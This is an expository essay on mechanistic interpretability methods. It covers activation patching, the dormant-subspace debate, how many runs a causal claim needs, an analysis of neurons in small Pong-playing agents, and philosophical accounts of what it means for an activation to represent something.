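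The proposed correction changes how distributed alignment search learns its directions. Training normally rewards only the intended output. The correction adds a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for the distance between the altered activations and the average activations on unaltered inputs that already have the values the patch is meant to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate. In a synthetic classification task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes left out of training.

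The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and it can't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. It also requires natural examples of the intended combination. In ordinary Pong, hardly any screens show the ball high and the opponent's paddle low, so a researcher who wants to change only the ball's height would have very few examples to average.

### Patching along an unused direction

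Researchers have disagreed about the role of inactive pathways in patching along a direction v. This kind of patch shifts the current activations along v until their component in that direction matches the donor's, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can change the output exactly as intended while using a pathway that is normally inactive.

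Their toy network has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output. H₁ equals x, H₂ is always 0, H₃ equals x, and the output is 2H₂ + H₃. So H₃ does the copying. H₁ varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and H₂ could affect the output but never varies. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that mixes H₁ and H₂ equally changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x = 5, so the normalised patching effect is 1, even though H₃ hasn't changed. The output changes because the patch uses the difference in H₁ between the two inputs to move H₂ away from 0.

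Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of the paper, report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, so the right name is Mary. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along it cut the right name's lead over the other name by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that lies in the null-space of the layer's output weights, patching cut the lead by only 13.5 percent. Patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8 percent. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the three corresponding patches cut the lead by 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 percent, where a cut above 100 percent means that the average lead reversed. They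 therefore recommend patching at points like the residual stream, which all the information must pass through, and checking more than the final output. Patching at such a point lowers the risk of the effect but doesn't remove it, because the toy network's hidden layer is also such a point.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, and Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the Makelov et al. paper. They point out that even H₃, the unit that does the copying, fails the null-space test. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along that remainder gives an output of only 1.8.

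This calculation depends on the remainder's length, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the remainder to length 1, as they say the original code did, would make the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, rescaling instead makes the apparent illusion vanish, because the output becomes 5. But the remainder of the suspect mixture of H₁ and H₂ points in the same direction, so the mixture also passes the test after rescaling. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the genuine direction from the spurious one in a network with a single output.

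The reply's objections to the GPT-2 evidence are more damaging. The patch that cut the lead by 46.7 percent reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything, but Makelov and colleagues regard the effect as significant for a single component. Makelov and colleagues also ran a test on facts about the world, training a separate direction on each pair of facts and evaluating it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return the donor's answer, and call for many training examples and separate test examples. The conference version itself suggests that the problem is worst when the search overfits a small dataset.

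Both sides expect directions of this kind to be common in real networks. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about a network's geometry that interpretability methods ought to uncover. Grant and colleagues, who include Christopher Potts, a co-author of the reply, count activity along a dormant direction as a form of divergence, because by definition it doesn't occur on natural inputs. That description seems the most useful. The toy patch reveals something true about what H₂ could do, but H₂ does no copying in the unaltered network. A researcher can find this out by recording how much each part of the direction varies without any intervention.

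### How many runs a causal claim needs

A patching result is also an average over a limited number of runs, and Asiaee treats it as an estimate. The researcher first specifies the population of inputs and interventions that the claim covers, draws independent samples from it and gives each a score between 0 and 1. To be within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

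A margin of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence requires 738 samples, and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. In a closed-loop test of Pong, each sample is a whole game. The final score has a range of 42 points, so 738 games would estimate the average score to within 2.1 points. The samples must also be independent, which rules out using 738 consecutive frames from a few rallies.

The formula is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously, one for each sample size. In Asiaee's simplest version, the margin after 738 samples is about 0.11 instead of 0.05. Another version adapts to how much the scores vary and can need far fewer samples. He tested it on a group of 13 attention heads, components that move information between words, in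 GPT-2 Small. The group restored 97 percent of a behaviour on average. The adaptive version needed 102 runs to establish that the true figure was at least 90 percent, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

Searching through many units further raises the number of runs needed, because the best of 64 results will look good partly by luck. The standard correction divides δ, the allowed probability of error, by the number of units tested. With a fixed sample size and a margin of 0.05, each of the 64 units in the Pong network's last dense layer would need 1,570 runs, or about 100,000 in total.

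Asiaee separates estimating an effect from identifying the causal structure behind it, and his intervals measure uncertainty only in the estimate. In the first example above, zeroing A has an effect of exactly 0 on every high-ball screen. In the toy network, patching along the mixture of H₁ and H₂ has an effect of exactly 1 for every pair of different inputs. More runs would narrow the intervals around these values but would not identify the causal structure.

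## Three neurons that play Pong

Backup units are hard to rule out in a layer of 64 because there are so many combinations to remove. If only three of the 64 are active, there are just seven. Norton's earlier study of Atari agents, a 2026 preprint, describes a Pong agent of this kind that wins by about 19 points a game. Norton's label for one of the three neurons goes beyond what his experiments support, even though such a small agent should be unusually easy to explain.

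### Why so few neurons are active

The agents have the usual convolutional and dense layers. Norton drew the weights of the convolutional layers, together called the encoder, at random, froze them, and trained only the later layers. The encoder therefore contains nothing learned from Pong, but it preserves much of what is on the screen. In the follow-up study, Norton used weighted sums of the outputs of six such encoders to predict the ball's position and the paddles' heights, with an R² between 0.832 and 0.985.

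During training, most neurons in the first dense layer stop responding. Norton counts a neuron as active if its average output is above 0.01. By this count, agents with frozen encoders ended with 1 to 11 active neurons in Pong, 19 to 26 in Breakout and about 42 in Space Invaders. He takes the number as a rough measure of how many independent variables the policy must follow in a game.

That was itself a claim about what the neurons represent, and the follow-up contradicts it. Norton subtracted the average Pong screen from every screen and retrained the same networks. His main measure this time counted a neuron as active if it responded on at least 1 percent of screens. By that measure, the number of active neurons rose from 3–6 to 59–63, although the game still had the same ball and paddles. By the earlier 0.01 rule, the retrained networks had 38–53.

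His explanation depends on a ratio he calls the offset. The encoder's outputs for one screen form a list of 3,136 numbers, and

offset = length of the average list / √(total variance of the lists)

Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that hardly changes, so the offset is large, with a median of 27.54 over 24 random encoders. Because of this offset, a unit with random weights usually gets a total with the same sign on every screen. If that sign is negative, the unit always outputs zero and receives no training signal. Subtracting the average screen removes the offset but also changes the overall size of the inputs, and the Pong experiments don't separate the two effects. Either way, an agent with three active neurons is no evidence that Pong has about three variables.

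### Keeping and removing the active neurons

Norton tested the active neurons with two kinds of zero ablation. In the keep test, he set all the inactive neurons to zero and let the agent play. In the remove test, he set all the active ones to zero. The first three agents below had the same training recipe and differed only in their random encoders. Norton trained the fourth with different software and did not freeze its encoder.

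| Encoder | Active neurons, of 64 | Score | Score after removing the active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21.0 |
| Frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21.0 |
| Trained | 64 | +19.7 | −21.0 |

Norton concludes that the active set is necessary at every size. For the agent with 64 active neurons, this conclusion is not very informative, because he removed the entire layer. Each unit in the next layer then outputs max(0, b), where b is its bias, whatever is on the screen. The action logits are therefore constant too, so the agent presses the same button for the whole game.

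Nearly the same thing happens in the agents with 5, 7 or 11 active neurons, because their other neurons were already close to zero. The fall to −21 mainly shows that an agent can't win at Pong by pressing only one button. Another agent in the study had no active neurons after training, and it scored −21 before Norton removed anything.

He also ran the remove test 47 times during the training of the three frozen agents, and they scored −21 every time. In his view, the active set was already necessary after 5 million steps, before the agents could play. But at that stage two of the three agents scored −21.00, the lowest possible score, with nothing removed, so the ablation could not lower their scores.

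The keep test left the scores almost unchanged. In one frozen agent outside the table, the score went from +15.2 to +14.8. We would also expect roughly this result, since setting a neuron to zero changes little if its average output is below 0.01. The test can still detect a neuron that is usually silent but responds strongly on a few important screens. Norton used the two tests together in the follow-up. They passed in the first Breakout experiments but failed in three others, so a neuron's average output isn't always a good guide to whether the agent depends on it.

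For the frozen Pong agents, the keep test supports the conclusion that nearly all the information about the screen that the later layers use passes through 5, 7 or 11 numbers.

### A game that can be played blind

In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Cars push the chicken back but don't end the game, so an agent that always presses "up" scores about 22 without using the screen at all. The best agents score about 33.5. Norton ran the remove test on both dense layers:

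| Encoder | Active in first dense layer | Score | First layer's active neurons removed | Second layer's active neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| Frozen | 5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 22.4 |
| Trained | 57 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| Trained | 62 | 30–31 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first agent's four active neurons make no difference to its score, and Norton calls such neurons vestigial. This is a good reason not to treat every active neuron as important. He regards the second agent's five neurons as a genuine information bottleneck, because removing them cuts the score to zero.

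The last column makes that doubtful. Removing the active neurons of either layer makes the later computation nearly constant, so the agent presses the same button throughout. The remaining biases seem to favour "up" after one removal, which scores 22.4, and a different button after the other, which scores nothing. The intact agent did no better than one that always presses "up", so its five neurons may only bias it towards "up" and carry no useful information about the traffic. The agent with 62 active neurons clearly uses the screen, but the evidence for this is its intact score of 30 or more, which constant pressing can't reach, rather than the effect of removing neurons.

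### Neuron 54

The agent with three active neurons learned Pong over 200 million steps. Its active neurons are numbers 42, 47 and 54 in the first dense layer. Norton measured how well each one separates the policy's actions and how closely it follows the value head's estimate of future reward.

| Neuron | Fisher ratio | Correlation with the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
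| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

The Fisher ratio compares how much a neuron's activation varies between groups of screens with how much it varies within each group. Here the groups are the screens on which the policy chose up, down or stay. Suppose a neuron averages 4 before upward moves and 2 before downward moves, and the two moves are equally common. Each average is 1 away from the overall average of 3, so the variance between the groups is 1. If the variance within each group is 4, the ratio is 1/4, or 0.25. Neuron 54's ratio of 0.014 means that its average is almost the same whichever action the policy takes.

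Yet setting neuron 54 to zero cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton explains the drop by calling neuron 54 a value encoder. The policy and value heads share the first dense layer, so in his view neurons 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of action and neuron 54 mainly supports the estimate of reward. He adds that a small nonlinear model can predict the value estimate from all three neurons with an R² of 0.993.

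### Does the label fit?

Norton doesn't raise the objections below, but they follow from his numbers and the layout of the network. The correlations of neurons 42 and 54 with the value estimate differ in strength by only 0.003. Norton computed his activation statistics from 1,000 frames, which leaves a correlation of this size uncertain by about 0.02 even if the frames are independent. If the correlation makes neuron 54 a value encoder, neuron 42 is one too. The R² of 0.993 doesn't help distinguish them. The value head gets nearly all its information about the screen from these three neurons, so a flexible enough model of all three should be able to reproduce its output.

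The larger problem with the label is that the value head doesn't choose actions, so ablating neuron 54 must have caused the whole 12-point loss by changing the policy head's output. The neuron might still represent something like expected reward, which the policy might use to choose its moves. But the ablation is evidence that neuron 54 affects the choice of action, the role the label was meant to play down.

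A neuron can matter to the policy and still have a Fisher ratio near zero. Neuron 54 may supply a nearly constant offset, acting as an extra bias. Its small variations could still correlate with the value estimate, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

The large offset of Pong's encoder outputs makes this plausible. At the start of training, a unit that is on for every screen usually has a large output that varies little relative to its size. Training changes the weights, so checking whether neuron 54 still behaves this way would require recording the average and spread of its output.

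Another possibility is an interaction with the other neurons. Guyon and Elisseeff make the general point in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (2003): a variable that is useless by itself can be useful together with others. In a made-up Pong policy, neuron A gives the height of the ball, neuron B gives the height of the agent's own paddle, and the policy moves up only when A is greater than B. Four screens are equally common:

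| A | B | Intact policy | B set to 0 | B set to its average, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | down | down | down |
| 2 | 1 | up | up | down |
| 4 | 5 | down | up | up |
| 6 | 5 | up | up | up |

Neuron B averages 3 before each move, so its Fisher ratio is exactly 0, while A's is 0.25. But the policy can't choose correctly without B. Zeroing B produces one wrong move in four, and fixing it at its average produces two in four. Here, a neuron that "barely separates the actions" would represent something as ordinary as a paddle's height.

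Mean ablation would help to distinguish a constant offset from an interaction. If neuron 54 matters only because of its usual level, fixing it at its average should bring the score back to about +19. If the score stays well below that, the policy depends on how the neuron's activation changes from screen to screen. An intermediate score would suggest that both matter. Even a clear result would not show what the neuron represents, since mean ablation would lower the score whether the neuron carried expected reward or the paddle's height.

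Choosing between those labels would require comparing the neuron's activity with the positions of objects on the screen. No appendix to the preprint, including the one that analyzes the three neurons, reports a test against the positions of the ball or the paddles. The only probe in the appendices predicts an expert agent's actions from the encoder's outputs, with 90.9 percent accuracy. The position measurements in the follow-up also used the encoder's outputs rather than the active neurons after them.

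Such a test might not yield a simple label for each neuron. Three numbers can't in general encode the five or so independent variables that Norton counts in Pong, so the neurons probably mix some of them or leave some out.

The preprint has a single author, and its analysis of individual neurons covers one training run. Other frozen Pong agents in the study, with 4, 6 or 8 active neurons, also played at expert level. Their neurons may have different roles, and the study does not show whether any of these agents has a counterpart to neuron 54.

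## What it takes for an activation to represent an object's position

Comparing neuron 54 with the positions of the ball and the paddles would show what its activation varies with. Whether the neuron represents any of those positions is a further question, because researchers use the word "represents" for several different claims. Consider a unit in a Pong policy whose activation rises from 0 to 8 as the ball moves from the bottom of the screen to the top, and suppose we measure heights on the same scale. "This unit represents the ball's height" could mean that:

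- the unit's activation correlates with the ball's height;
- someone could decode the height from the activation;
- later layers use the activation as information about the height;
- the activation can be wrong about the height.

Correlation is the weakest of these claims. A unit that outputs 8 whenever the ball is in the top half of the screen, and 0 otherwise, has a correlation of 0.87 with the ball's height if all heights are equally common. But the best guesses of the height from its output are 2 and 6, which can be wrong by a quarter of the screen. The unit that rises gradually is more informative because we can read the height directly from its activation.

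Even perfect decoding doesn't show that the agent uses the unit to choose its moves, because the unit may affect only the value head. To test this, a researcher could find a screen with the ball at height 6 and the agent's paddle at height 4, and set the unit to 2. If the later layers treat the activation as the ball's height, the paddle should move down. If the paddle just stops, the unit affects play, but we have little reason to think it does so by supplying a position.

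Suppose the ball's height is 6 but the unit's activation is 2, and the paddle moves down and misses. If setting the unit to 6 makes the policy return the shot, the wrong value explains the miss. But calling the value "wrong" assumes that the activation is supposed to match the ball's height, and a correlation between the two can't show that it is.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property and proposes a test for each. She wrote about language models, but her definitions apply to any network that performs a task, which she defines as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are. For Pong, the inputs are screens, and the measure could be how often the policy chooses a move that lets it return the ball.

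Her information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. If Z is the ball's height and h the activations, the amount of information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the height before we see the activations and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose we divide the screen into eight bands and the ball is equally likely to be in any of them, so H(Z) is 3 bits. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If a probe has an average loss of 1 bit on new screens, we can therefore estimate that the activations carry at least 2 bits about the height. A probe that fails proves much less, because a better one might succeed.

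The use criterion requires the network to use this information for the task. To test this, the researcher makes the activations less informative about the height, as measured by every probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way". In an example that Harding credits to a referee, a language model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after a singular subject. If removing the information about grammatical number produces an even split, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", its answer may be worse, but the change isn't evidence that the model was using number.

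By this standard, Norton's removal of all the active neurons did not test whether a Pong agent uses the ball's height, because it also deleted the information about the paddles.

The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations could, in principle, be wrong about the property. To test this, the researcher takes an input on which the network fails and shifts the activations until the probes predict the true value, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves as expected, the original activations misrepresented the property. Changing the Pong unit from 2 to 6 is a simple version of this test. Patching in the unit's value from another screen with the ball at 6 is a slightly different test because, as Harding points out, it assumes that the activation is right about that other screen.

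*Representation in large language models* accepts nearly the same information criterion but does not require that a representation can be wrong, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right as a point about definitions, but when a policy sometimes misses, it is useful to know whether a wrong value in the unit caused the miss.

Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. She says that they do little to determine which of several properties an activation represents. If two properties are so closely correlated that a researcher can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. In ordinary Pong, the positions of the ball and the opponent's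 paddle are almost this closely correlated.

### Information, usability and use

Much of the disagreement about whether a unit represents something comes from people using the word "represent" at different levels. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three, based on how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and nearly every hidden unit in the Pong network represents the screen. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that later parts of the system could use. At Level 3, the system must also use the information.

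The format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. The four frames that a Pong policy receives contain nearly everything needed to work out where the ball will reach the paddle, but no weighted sum of the pixels gives the answer, because the ball bounces and its travel time depends on its speed. The policy's intermediate layers add no information about the ball, but they can compute the arrival point and put it in a form that a later unit could extract with one weighted sum.

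Baker and colleagues expect each level to suit different research, and the levels are not a ranking. Zhang's probes provide Level 2 evidence, which is enough to build a ball detector from a network's activations. An ablation that lowers the score is relevant to Level 3 because it shows that the policy uses the unit.

What counts as an error also depends on the level. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual system carries as much information as before, so at Level 1 we have no basis for saying that it misrepresents the object's location. For Level 2, they imagine a brain area that responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If only information matters, the area represents "a face or a face-like object" and is correct both times, but if its task is to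 identify other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

At Level 3, a researcher starts with an actual error and looks for the state that caused it. Baker and colleagues also distinguish misrepresentation from misuse, in which a state is accurate but a later part of the system uses it incorrectly. In Pong, the ball might be at 6 while the paddle heads for 2. If the unit's activation is 2, that suggests the error arose in the unit or the layers before it, whereas an activation of 6 suggests it arose in the layers after it.

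### Causes and the disjunction problem

All these tests start with a proposed property, such as the ball's height. Philosophers have also asked what makes a state mean one thing rather than another that fits equally well. The simplest answer is that a state means whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains two objections to this answer by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

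One problem for causal theories of representation is that every cause is part of a chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image produces activity in the brain, so a causal theory must explain why this activity means "dog" and not "dog-shaped image". In Pong, the ball's position in the game's memory determines which pixels are bright, and those pixels determine the activations of the early layers. The unit's activation depends on the position, the pixels and the early layers.

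The other objection is that, on a purely causal account, a state can never be wrong. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, we want to call that an error. But if a state means whatever causes it, this one means "dog, or horse in poor light", and it is right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It would arise in Pong if a unit that responded to the ball during play also responded to the opponent's paddle after each point, when there is no ball on the screen. The unit would then mean "the ball, or the opponent's paddle when there is no ball", and its response to the paddle would not count as an error.

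Replacing "causes" with "carries information about" does not by itself solve the problem. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which means that smoke from a machine does not carry the information that there is a fire. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false. Statistical notions of information, such as the one behind Harding's probes, allow individual errors, but a unit that carries information about the ball usually also carries information about many other things. Landau and Keren conclude that correlations cannot determine content by themselves.

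Still, knowing what causes a unit's activation lets us rule out many labels. If the unit changes when only the ball moves and stays the same when only the opponent's paddle moves, a causal theorist has good grounds to reject the label "opponent's paddle". The experiment would not show whether the unit represents the ball or the patch of bright pixels that depicts it.

### Function, frogs and flies

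A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why animals have hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, all claim that content depends at least partly on functions. Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed versions in which a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the organism respond to. If the brain state in the horse example had the function of indicating dogs, it would be wrong when something else triggered it on a dark night.

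The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In the wild these are usually flies or other prey, but the frog also snaps at things it can't eat. The brain state that triggers the snap might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". "Fly" seems too narrow, since the frog gains just as much from catching another edible insect. Millikan emphasises the systems that use a state, which favours "food", because the snapping reflex survived by putting food in the frog's stomach. Neander instead emphasises the systems that produce a state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement and can't detect nutrition, which favours "small dark moving thing".

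Neuroscientists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, responds to moving dark spots and controls the frog's snap at prey, but Baker and colleagues report that people still dispute what this response represents. They also discuss studies in which frogs attacked cardboard cutouts that had the shape and movement of worms. This suggests that the frogs rely on features the cutouts and worms share. But the attacks don't settle whether the state in the tectum means "food", in which case it is wrong about the cardboard, or "small moving thing", in which case it is right. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* lists this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to the approach.

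In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, which Harding uses to motivate her criteria, a function can come from learning as well as from natural selection, so the parts of a trained Pong policy can have functions even though the policy did not evolve. A component represents a property if its correlation with that property helps to explain how the system performs a task it has learned. The Pong policy has learned to win points, and a component's correlation with the ball's height explains why the policy returns shots. The component may also correlate with the opponent's paddle, but this helps the explanation only because that paddle follows the ball. Shea's account therefore seems to favour "ball height" as what the component represents.

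A unit may represent the ball's height even if it responds only to the opponent's paddle. Suppose a unit in one of the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained works this way, and someone edits the game so the opponent no longer follows the ball. If what the unit represents depends on how later layers learned to use it, which is to meet the ball, then it represents the ball's height through the paddle's position and is now wrong. If it depends on what earlier layers learned to respond to, then the unit still represents the paddle correctly, and only the environment has changed. On either account, we would expect the policy to miss the ball. Labeling a unit "ball height" in the first sense therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy responds to the ball itself.

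To settle the Pong case on a function-based account, we would need evidence about training as well as about the finished network. For example, researchers could train a second policy against an opponent that moves independently of the ball and check whether a similar unit develops. If one does, tracking the ball is enough to make such a unit useful. This would be indirect evidence about the original unit, which developed when the two heights moved together.

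### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, now known as Swampman. Swampman behaves exactly as the original would, but neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain. On a theory that grounds content in history, such as teleosemantics, his thoughts are therefore about nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* calls this implication the most important reason the author's colleagues gave for not adopting teleosemantics.

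According to Landau and Keren, Shea replies by accepting that a new Swampman has no settled representational content. But Swampman's internal states can acquire content once he interacts with the world, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. A theory of this kind can therefore also apply to neural networks, which learn but did not evolve.

Suppose someone sets the weights of a Pong network at random and happens to get exactly the weights that training would have produced. The random network plays as well as the trained one, and every probe and intervention gives the same result on both. On Shea's account, the trained network's activations can represent the ball, but the random network's cannot, at least until it learns something. This distinction seems odd if we want to predict how a network will play, since the difference in history doesn't affect that,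 but it makes more sense if we want to explain why the network has a unit that tracks the ball.

Norton's frozen encoders are a less far-fetched case. Their outputs carry information about the ball's position, although the encoders never learned to indicate it. The dense layers after them did learn from reward which of those outputs to use. A theory that bases content on how a state is used can therefore assign content to the outputs, but a theory that requires learning to have shaped whatever produces the state cannot.

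### Role in the system

Swampman poses no special problem if content depends on how a system works now. Philosophers including Robert Cummins and Ned Block have tied a state's content to its role, which consists of what normally produces the state and what the state affects. In the strongest form of this view, conceptual role semantics, content consists entirely of that role.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates what representation requires with a small circuit that receives two shapes and two facial expressions. One variable equals 1 if the shapes match, another equals 1 if the expressions match, and the output indicates whether the two variables are equal. The second variable meets all of Harding's criteria for representing "same expression". It always correlates with whether the expressions match, the circuit depends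 on it to produce the correct output, and setting it to 0 when both faces are smiling makes the output wrong. If a neural network has the same causal structure, the activations that correspond to this variable also represent "same expression".

Error is harder to explain when the match between network and circuit is imperfect. Suppose the network treats one pair of different faces as the same. We could say that it misrepresents them, or we could describe the network with a slightly different circuit that includes this exception, in which case there is no error. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some causal models to others that may fit better. They suggest that we might prefer a simpler model because it may predict more, or that a wider system may treat the odd response as an error and correct it. Similarly, if a Pong unit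 tracks the ball's height except when the ball is in the top corner, we can call its response there an error only if we prefer the description "ball height" to "ball height, except in the top corner".

A role defined entirely inside the network also doesn't determine which outside object an activation represents. The later layers may subtract the activation for the agent's own paddle from the unit's activation and move the paddle up if the result is positive. This would show that the unit supplies a target height, but not which object's height it is. Harding notes that role theorists can add a separate account of reference, or let the role extend beyond the network. In Pong, the extended role includes the paddle moving level with the ball on the screen and the ball coming back. To settle what the unit represents on a role-based account, a researcher would therefore need to trace how the network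 computes and uses the activation, then check what the resulting movements achieve in the game.

### "The ball is here" and "go here"

So far the candidates have all been descriptions of the screen. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes descriptive content, which informs, from directive (or imperative) content, which gets its recipient to bring something about. Ward (2026) argues that philosophers have concentrated on descriptive states, although neuroscientists also regularly attribute motor commands and error signals to the brain. A policy exists to produce actions, so we should expect some of its units to be closer to commands than to reports. The cheese channels in the maze agent, for example, might carry a belief about where the cheese is or a motivation to go there.

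Evidence about what produces an activation bears mainly on what the activation describes. If the ball is at height 6, a unit that describes the ball's height should have the same activation whether the agent's paddle is at 3 or at 8. A unit that commands an upward move should be active when the paddle is at 3 and inactive when it is at 8.

Evidence about what an activation produces bears more directly on directive content, but the researcher has to choose the screen carefully. Raising a unit's activation will usually send the paddle up whether the unit describes the ball's height or commands an upward move. A screen with the ball at height 2 and the agent's paddle at height 8 can separate the two cases. If the unit describes the ball's height, raising its activation from 2 to 5 should still leave the paddle moving down, because 5 is below 8. If the unit commands an upward move, raising its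 activation should make that move more likely even on this screen.

This distinction would be hard to apply to some units. A unit might represent the gap between the ball and the agent's own paddle, which amounts to both "the ball is 3 above the paddle" and "go up 3". Its activation changes with the paddle's position, and raising it always favours moving up, so it passes both tests for a command. Millikan called states with both kinds of content "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A researcher could still look for screens where the description applies but the command does not, such as those where the ball is travelling away and the policy does not chase it. The descriptive label fits better if the unit still tracks the gap on those screens, while the directive label fits better if the unit becomes inactive.

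## Why intervention results can leave meaning undecided

A researcher can distinguish the labels "the ball is here" and "go here" for an activation by choosing the screen, for example by moving the agent's paddle. Many intervention studies, however, change only the activation and take their screens from ordinary play. In those studies, some labels fit the results equally well no matter how many experiments the researcher runs.

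### The argument

Let x be the observation and h(x) the activation of the unit under study. The rest of the network combines this activation with everything else it receives from the observation:

output = g(h(x), x)

The function h covers everything before the unit. The function g covers everything after it, along with any route from the screen to the action that bypasses the unit. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

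1. Setting the unit to a chosen value v replaces h(x) with v, so the output becomes g(v, x).
2. The expression g(v, x) doesn't contain the function h. Two networks with the same g will therefore give the same result for every v and every x, even if their units respond to different things.
3. What a unit stands for depends at least partly on what it responds to, which is a fact about h.
4. Therefore, setting the unit to chosen values can't settle by itself what the unit stands for.

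The first premise is the definition of a hard intervention, and the second is algebra. The third is a claim about meaning, which a philosopher could reject.

A researcher can still measure h by running the network on any screen and reading off h(x). Comparing the altered network with the unaltered one also gives a result that depends on h, because the effect of zeroing the unit is g(0, x) − g(h(x), x). But if two units have the same activation on every screen in the experiment, g(h(x), x) is the same for both, and the comparison can't distinguish them.

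### Three agents that behave alike

Consider three invented Pong agents, with heights on a scale from 0 to 1. The ball's height is b and the height of the opponent's paddle is o. During training the opponent always stays level with the ball, so b = o. Each agent chooses its moves using one unit:

- In the ball agent, h = b.
- In the opponent agent, h = o.
- In the average agent, h = (b + o)/2.

All three have their own paddle at 0.5. They move up when h is above that height and down when it is below.

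| Intervention | Ball agent | Opponent agent | Average agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp h at 0.9 | up | up | up |
| Set h to 0 | down | down | down |
| Patch from a donor with b = o = 0.8 | h = 0.8, up | h = 0.8, up | h = 0.8, up |
| Patch from a donor with b = 0.8, o = 0.1 | h = 0.8, up | h = 0.1, down | h = 0.45, down |

Clamping and zeroing can't distinguish the agents, because the agents have the same g. Patching could in principle, because it produces g(h(x′), x), where x′ is the donor screen, and this depends on h. But only the value of h for that donor matters, and the three units have the same value for every donor where b = o. Whole games wouldn't distinguish the agents either, as long as the opponent stayed level with the ball.

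These interventions do rule out some labels. If the researcher clamps h at several values and also moves the agent's paddle, the agent always heads for height h. The unit therefore supplies a height to aim for, so it can't stand for the score or the ball's speed, and it isn't a simple command to go up. This is true of all three agents, although they differ in where the height comes from.

When the donor has the ball at 0.8 and the opponent at 0.1, the ball agent moves up, while the average agent and the opponent agent move down. To tell those two apart, the researcher can repeat the patch on a screen where the agent's own paddle is at 0.3. The average agent now moves up, because the average of the ball and opponent positions, 0.45, is above 0.3, while the opponent agent still moves down.

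So patching can provide evidence about meaning if the donor screens vary the ball and the opponent independently. Most of that evidence comes from the independent variation, because a researcher could get the same values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.45 without intervening, by showing each network the new screen and recording the unit. The patch adds evidence that the later layers use those values to choose a move.

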